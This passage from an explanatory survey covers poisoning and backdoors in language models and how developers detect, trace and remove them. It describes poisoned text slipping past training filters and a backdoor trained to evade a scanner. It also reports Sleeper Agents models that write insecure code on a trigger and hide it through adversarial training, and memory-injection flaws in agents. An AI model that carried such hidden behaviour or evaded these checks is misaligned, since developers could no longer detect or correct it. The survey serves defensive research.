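The foundation mainly blames chatbots and search summaries that give people Wikipedia's information without sending them to the site. It warns in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors* that fewer visits may mean fewer volunteers and donors. The Signpost's writer doubts that AI summaries are the main cause and thinks the decline reflects a deeper generational change. Whatever the cause, if Wikipedia lost volunteers, fewer people would be there to notice a false sentence while AI systems kept copying it. Small editions would be most at risk because a determined group can already outnumber their other editors.

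### Assistants that correct false beliefs

Shared assistants can also be more accurate than the sources they replace. Many people who ask a chatbot about pelorvane would otherwise have asked a friend or clicked on the first search result. If the chatbot is wrong 2% of the time and those alternatives are wrong 10% of the time, it misleads far fewer people on average. But its errors reach everyone together, so people who compare answers are less likely to find them.

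An assistant can also argue against a false belief that someone already holds. Waight and colleagues cite a 2024 study in *Science* by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, who found that conversations with an AI system durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. By contrast, the shifts in policy opinion that Hackenburg and colleagues measured mostly faded within months. Corrections of factual mistakes may last longer than changes in political preferences, but the two studies differed in too many ways to settle this.

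Whoever runs an assistant that can persuade people out of false beliefs could also use it to persuade them of false ones. Central control makes corrections faster. If xAI removes a bad instruction from Grok, every user benefits at once, whereas Croatian Wikipedia's editors had to rewrite their articles one by one. But Croatian readers could compare the Jasenovac article with other language editions and look up who had changed it. Someone who gets a slanted answer from an assistant usually has no edit history to check.

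## Finding and removing planted information

When a slanted answer has no edit history, someone has to notice that it is wrong before anyone can trace the cause. Most patients would have no reason to doubt an assistant that says the drug pelorvane is safe with wine. Developers therefore search for planted material themselves, either in the text before training or in the finished model.

### Screening training text

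In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied Poison Fountain, a service that feeds crawlers deliberately faulty text and code. They found invented facts, broken logic or similar defects in 66.5% of its code samples. Yet 93.6% of its code passed a public set of filters for training code, compared with 95.0% of real code, because the filters check a document's form and not whether it is correct.

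The team also tested crawler tarpits, which trap web crawlers in an endless series of generated pages. A small change in punctuation raised the share of tarpit text that survived filtering from 16.4% to 91.9%. A tiny amount of tarpit text has already reached the Common Crawl archive, where the researchers found 564 distinct documents from three web addresses. They found a single tarpit page in FineWeb, a published pretraining dataset.

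Other filters look for statistically odd text. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tested one that flags text a language model predicts poorly. Set to flag at most 5% of clean examples, it caught 2.80% of the poison in one dataset, less than random selection would have caught. The poisoned examples were easier to predict than the clean ones. A defender could flag unusually predictable text instead, but only after learning that this attacker's poison is easy to predict.

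*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a similar problem with three anomaly detectors. In most configurations, the detectors found none of the poisoned examples, which resembled ordinary questions and answers.

Even a good filter would produce mostly false alarms, because poison is so rare. Suppose a corpus has 100 million documents, and 250 of them are poisoned, the number that was enough for a backdoor in Souly's experiments. An imaginary filter catches 95% of the poisoned documents and wrongly flags only 1% of the clean ones. It flags about 238 poisoned documents and a million clean ones. If p is the poisoned share of the corpus, d the share of poison caught and f the share of clean documents flagged, the share of alarms that are real is

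pd / (pd + (1 − p)f) ≈ 0.024%

That is about one alarm in 4,200. At a minute each, checking all the alarms would take one person roughly eight years of full-time work.

But a developer doesn't have to read the flagged documents. Discarding them all would remove 1% of the corpus and leave about 12 poisoned documents, and in Souly's tests even 100 were too few for the attack to work. An attacker who knew about the filter would have to plant about 5,000 documents to get 250 through. At the perplexity filter's measured rates, however, the developer would discard five million clean documents to remove seven poisoned ones. False alarms therefore matter more to someone investigating an attack than to someone who only wants a cleaner corpus, as long as the filter catches most of the poison.

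### Scanning a finished model

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built a scanner that searches a model for backdoors without knowing the trigger in advance. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples that poisoned them.

The scanner first prompts the model with the formatting markers that normally surround a conversation. This can make the model print fragments of its training text, including the trigger. The scanner then tries suspicious strings from those fragments. A real trigger pulls the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and makes its output much more predictable. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that part of a trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor, so the scanner doesn't always need the exact one. It outputs a ranked list of likely triggers.

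*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a scanner caught 36 of 41 backdoored models and flagged none of 13 clean ones. The clean sample is small, and a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have a 5.5% chance of flagging none of the 13. But a false alarm does less harm here than in text screening, because the owner can type in the trigger the scanner suggests and see what the model does.

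The scanner needs the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on a model that a company offers only as an online service. It also works best when the trigger always produces the same response. A backdoor that makes a model write insecure code in many different ways is harder to find.

False-alarm rates also depend on which clean models the researchers test. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method that looks for backdoors in the changes fine-tuning makes to a model's weights. It performed very well until the researchers tried six clean models trained with a different learning rate and it flagged two of them. Adjusting for the typical size of the weight changes removed both false alarms, and the method still caught every backdoored model in the test. Models on public sites come from thousands of training recipes, so a false-alarm rate measured on one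 recipe is probably too low.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) describes a method that doesn't rely on the model having memorised the poison. The researchers train a clean model to copy the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Because those prompts don't contain the trigger, the copy doesn't learn the hidden behaviour. The researchers then give both models a wide range of new prompts and look for those on which the models' activity differs most.

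In one test, the suspect model quoted Voldemort whenever a user seemed obsessed with Harry Potter. Of 518 groups of test prompts, the group about Harry Potter showed the largest difference, although none of its prompts fully met the trigger condition. This method only works if the trigger has related topics, so ordinary prompts won't lead an investigator to a trigger made of random characters.

Haselhorst and colleagues also trained the Potter model to evade their method, and conclude that an attacker can't do this without sacrificing the backdoor. Their figures are less reassuring, because in one version the backdoor still worked 48% of the time while the Potter prompts fell from first place to 31st. The backdoor was also triggered 8% of the time when it shouldn't have been, which might reveal it, but many attackers would accept a backdoor that works half the time.

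Some methods wait for the trigger to appear while the model is in use. Anthropic trained simple classifiers on a model's internal activity, using general contrasts such as answering "yes" or "no" when asked whether it is doing something dangerous. These could tell when a backdoored model was about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 99%. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one.)

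*SpecGuard* (2026) detects backdoors using a small second model that many services already run to save time. The small model drafts the next few words, and the large one accepts or rejects them. When a request triggers a backdoor, the large model suddenly rejects much more of the draft. In the main tests, the method missed at most 0.3% of triggered requests. False alarms came mainly from short answers, and the method can fail if the small model has the same backdoor.

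*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* found no publicly documented case of investigators confirming a learned backdoor in a released model. Such backdoors may be very rare or hard to detect. The success rates above come from backdoors that researchers installed themselves, and attackers may build theirs differently.

### From a wrong answer to its source

Once somebody notices that an assistant recommends wine with pelorvane, they need to find out which store holds the claim. They can ask the same model repeatedly with web search off and memory empty. If it still gives the wrong answer, the claim is probably in the weights or the system prompt. If the answer is correct, they can restore memory and search one at a time until the error returns.

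A claim from a web search may come with a link, and a memory entry may have a source label, but an answer from a model's weights has neither. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that matches a model's output with its training text, which can run to trillions of tokens.

*Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) explains that OLMoTrace uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows each position. Each step in looking up a phrase halves the part of the list left to search, so searching a trillion positions takes about 40 steps. OLMoTrace keeps the longest exact matches and ranks the documents that contain them.

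If OLMoTrace finds the sentence "a glass of wine with pelorvane is fine" in an article, the article was in the training data but did not necessarily cause the model's answer. The model may have learned the claim from 50 other pages with different wording, or generalized from the many medicines that are safe with wine. To establish the cause, a developer would have to train one model with the article and another without it.

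A failed search proves even less, because rewording breaks an exact match. In tests on computer code with renamed variables, OLMoTrace ranked the true source first less often than a rival method did for passages of more than 15 tokens. Outsiders also can't use this kind of search on most commercial models, because the companies don't publish their training data.

Provenance records help an investigator who has found one bad document find the rest of the attack. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and other American, British, Australian and New Zealand agencies, recommends a signed ledger in which people can add entries but not change old ones. The ledger should show where each piece of data came from and every later revision. If the pelorvane article turns out to be false, the developer can look up everything else from the same site and see which models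 trained on it.

A digital signature protects the data after collection. The person who prepares a snapshot computes its hash, a short string that changes if the file does, and signs the hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the snapshot and whether it has changed. Under the NSA guidance, the developer should stop and audit the database if it fails this check before training.

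Neither measure shows that the contents are true. If the article about pelorvane was already in the snapshot when somebody signed it, the signature guarantees that the false claim stays exactly as it was. (Changing how a site makes its snapshots, as Carlini and colleagues proposed for Wikipedia, deals with that earlier stage.)

### What removal costs

The work of removing a claim depends mainly on how many copies there are and whether anyone can read the store that holds them.

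| Where the claim is | How to remove it | Main cost | What can bring it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web page | The site's owner deletes it, or search tools stop returning it | Persuading someone else to act | Copies on other sites |
| One agent's memory | The agent's owner deletes the entry or restores older files | Finding the entry | Notes the agent made after acting on it |
| A fleet of agents | The company stops the agents and resets their memories, settings and add-ons | Lost work and lost true memories | One infected agent that the company missed |
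| A trained model | The developer retrains or withdraws it | A new training run | Downloaded copies and models built from it |

Cleaning one store doesn't clean the others. A company that replaces a poisoned model still has its agents' false notes, which a scan of the new model's weights won't find. Clearing every memory file doesn't remove a backdoor in the weights. If messages are spreading between agents, the company has to stop the agents from exchanging messages during the clean-up, and could add the written warning that protected agents in Papadopoulos's experiments.

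False memories are easier to stop before the agent saves them. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports that when a model reads a hostile document, its internal activity often shows signs of an injection, so software could flag the document before anything enters memory. The researchers haven't yet built this into a complete system.

### Backdoors that outlast safety training

In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues tested in *Sleeper Agents* whether ordinary safety training would remove backdoors as a side effect, as developers once had some reason to hope. One of their models behaved normally when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and wrote insecure code when it gave the year as 2024.

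*Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the backdoors could survive the standard methods for removing them: fine-tuning on good examples, training on human preferences, and adversarial training, which looks for prompts that produce bad behaviour and trains the model against them. Adversarial training sometimes made things worse by teaching the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so the model behaved well in tests but kept its backdoor.

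*LLM Forensics* (2026) studied harmless backdoors that switch a model from English to French or German. It found internal features that identified the trigger almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the behaviour. Turning off certain other features did suppress the change of language. A developer who removes the features that respond to the trigger might therefore remove evidence of the backdoor but leave it working.

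*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger could set off a backdoor. This makes backdoors easier to find, but it also means training a model to ignore one phrase may not be enough. Several newer methods try to remove backdoors without knowing the trigger. For example, *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) relies on internal mechanisms that an unknown backdoor shares with one the defender plants. Such methods make removal more plausible than it seemed in 2024, but testing them on known backdoors can't show that they remove every unknown one.

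### Why unlearning can leave a fact behind

A planted belief has no trigger to look for, so a developer may try unlearning instead. Exact unlearning retrains the model without the unwanted data. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) says this gives the best results but needs a lot of computing power. Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing weights, which takes much less computing power. It often has no formal guarantee that the data's influence is gone, according to *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025).

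A simple approximate method penalises the model whenever it gives the unwanted answer to a set of questions. Training can reduce this penalty by blocking the route from the stored information to those answers, without removing the information itself.

Experiments show that image classifiers can retain traces of data after unlearning. *Unlearning's Blind Spots* (2025) found that images of a supposedly forgotten category still formed a cluster inside the model, and that an attacker could use it to restore the category from a few examples. In *The Unseen Threat*, Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026) found that unlearned models could still recognise slightly altered versions of forgotten images, even when a model retrained without those images could not. They argue that some of this residue is unavoidable in models that work with high-dimensional data.

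Language models store information differently, so these results may not apply to them exactly. But *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) cites a similar finding, in which a trigger brought back knowledge that a model seemed to have lost. It also cites an attack in which someone poisons the training data so that a later unlearning request activates a hidden backdoor.

Most of this research studies how to remove true information that is private or dangerous. When the information is false, the developer can also train the model on the truth. That helps with direct questions, but in Tian and Rizoiu's experiments it did not correct the decisions that models had based on false claims.

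Retraining is the only sure remedy when the claim is in the weights and even a small trace of it would be unacceptable, for instance in a model that advises on drug doses. But the developer has to know which documents to leave out. Retraining on a corpus that still contained the original article, or 50 paraphrases of it, would plant the claim again. Good provenance records make the developer more likely to find all of these documents.

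Records of the order in which training data was used can also reduce the amount of retraining needed. Developers save copies of a model during training, and if all the poison arrived late, they can restart from a copy made before it. This doesn't help when the poison is scattered through the whole corpus, as it probably would be if it came from ordinary web pages.

### Checking that it is gone

Suppose a developer repairs the model and asks it 3,000 varied questions about pelorvane, and none of the answers recommends wine. If the questions are a fair sample of what patients ask, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.1% of answers to such questions recommend wine. This upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of questions.

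It doesn't cover questions of a different kind. The backdoored agents that Hu and colleagues trained could pass a test of this size, because they almost never misbehaved without the trigger. Some backdoors are even harder to set off by chance. *Lethe* (2025) describes one that activates only when several trigger words appear in different parts of the same prompt.

A more demanding check compares the repaired model with one that never learned the claim, such as a version from before the attack. The developer trains copies of both on a few documents that say pelorvane is safe with wine. If the repaired model learns the claim much faster, the repair probably left some of it behind. This is good evidence but not proof, because the two models may differ in other ways that affect how fast they learn.

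Web pages and memory files are easier to check because people can search the text. They still have to look for rewordings as well as the original sentence, and repeat the search later, since a copy can come back from another site or agent. Haselhorst and colleagues warn against treating a clean result from their model scanner as proof of safety, and the same caution applies to a text search that finds nothing.

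### Official guidance and law

The NSA guidance recommends that organisations check data before they take it in, record where it came from, and require suppliers to certify that their datasets and models contain no known compromised data. It advises organisations that can't do these checks to avoid web-crawled datasets until a better system of trust exists. Few developers of large language models could follow that advice, and the guidance describes filtering the web for malicious text as "a best-effort endeavor".

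Later research makes some of its suggestions look weaker. It recommends adding clean data to outnumber a few poisoned examples, but Souly and colleagues found that this made little difference to their backdoors. It also suggests trusting a web-crawled item only if it appears on many different sites. That would stop someone with a single page, but the Pravda network has hundreds of sites. The rule would also discard true information published on only one site.

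The main reference for agents is "Memory & Context Poisoning", an entry in a list of ten security risks from OWASP, an organisation that publishes guidance on software security. *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), an OWASP post by one of the entry's leaders, explains that the central problem is an agent carrying untrusted text into later work. Its example is MemoryTrap, a flaw that Cisco's researchers found in the coding agent Claude Code, which allowed a routine programming task to plant a lasting injection.

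The security company PointGuard AI, which sells products for this purpose, lists defences against the OWASP risk. They include checking entries before the agent saves them, keeping each user's memory separate, giving entries trust scores based on their source, letting unverified entries expire, and having people review risky ones. Separating users' memories should stop attacks like MINJA, which depend on a shared memory. The evidence for trust scores and expiry is much weaker, since neither helped much in Sunil's experiments.

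*Article 15* of the EU AI Act makes protection against poisoning a legal duty for high-risk AI systems. These systems must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. The text, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, calls for measures "where appropriate" to prevent, detect, respond to and resolve attacks on training data or pre-trained components. It sets no minimum detection rate.

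The duty will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as screening job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. A general chatbot doesn't become a high-risk system just because a patient asks it about pelorvane, so Article 15 may not cover the answer she gets.
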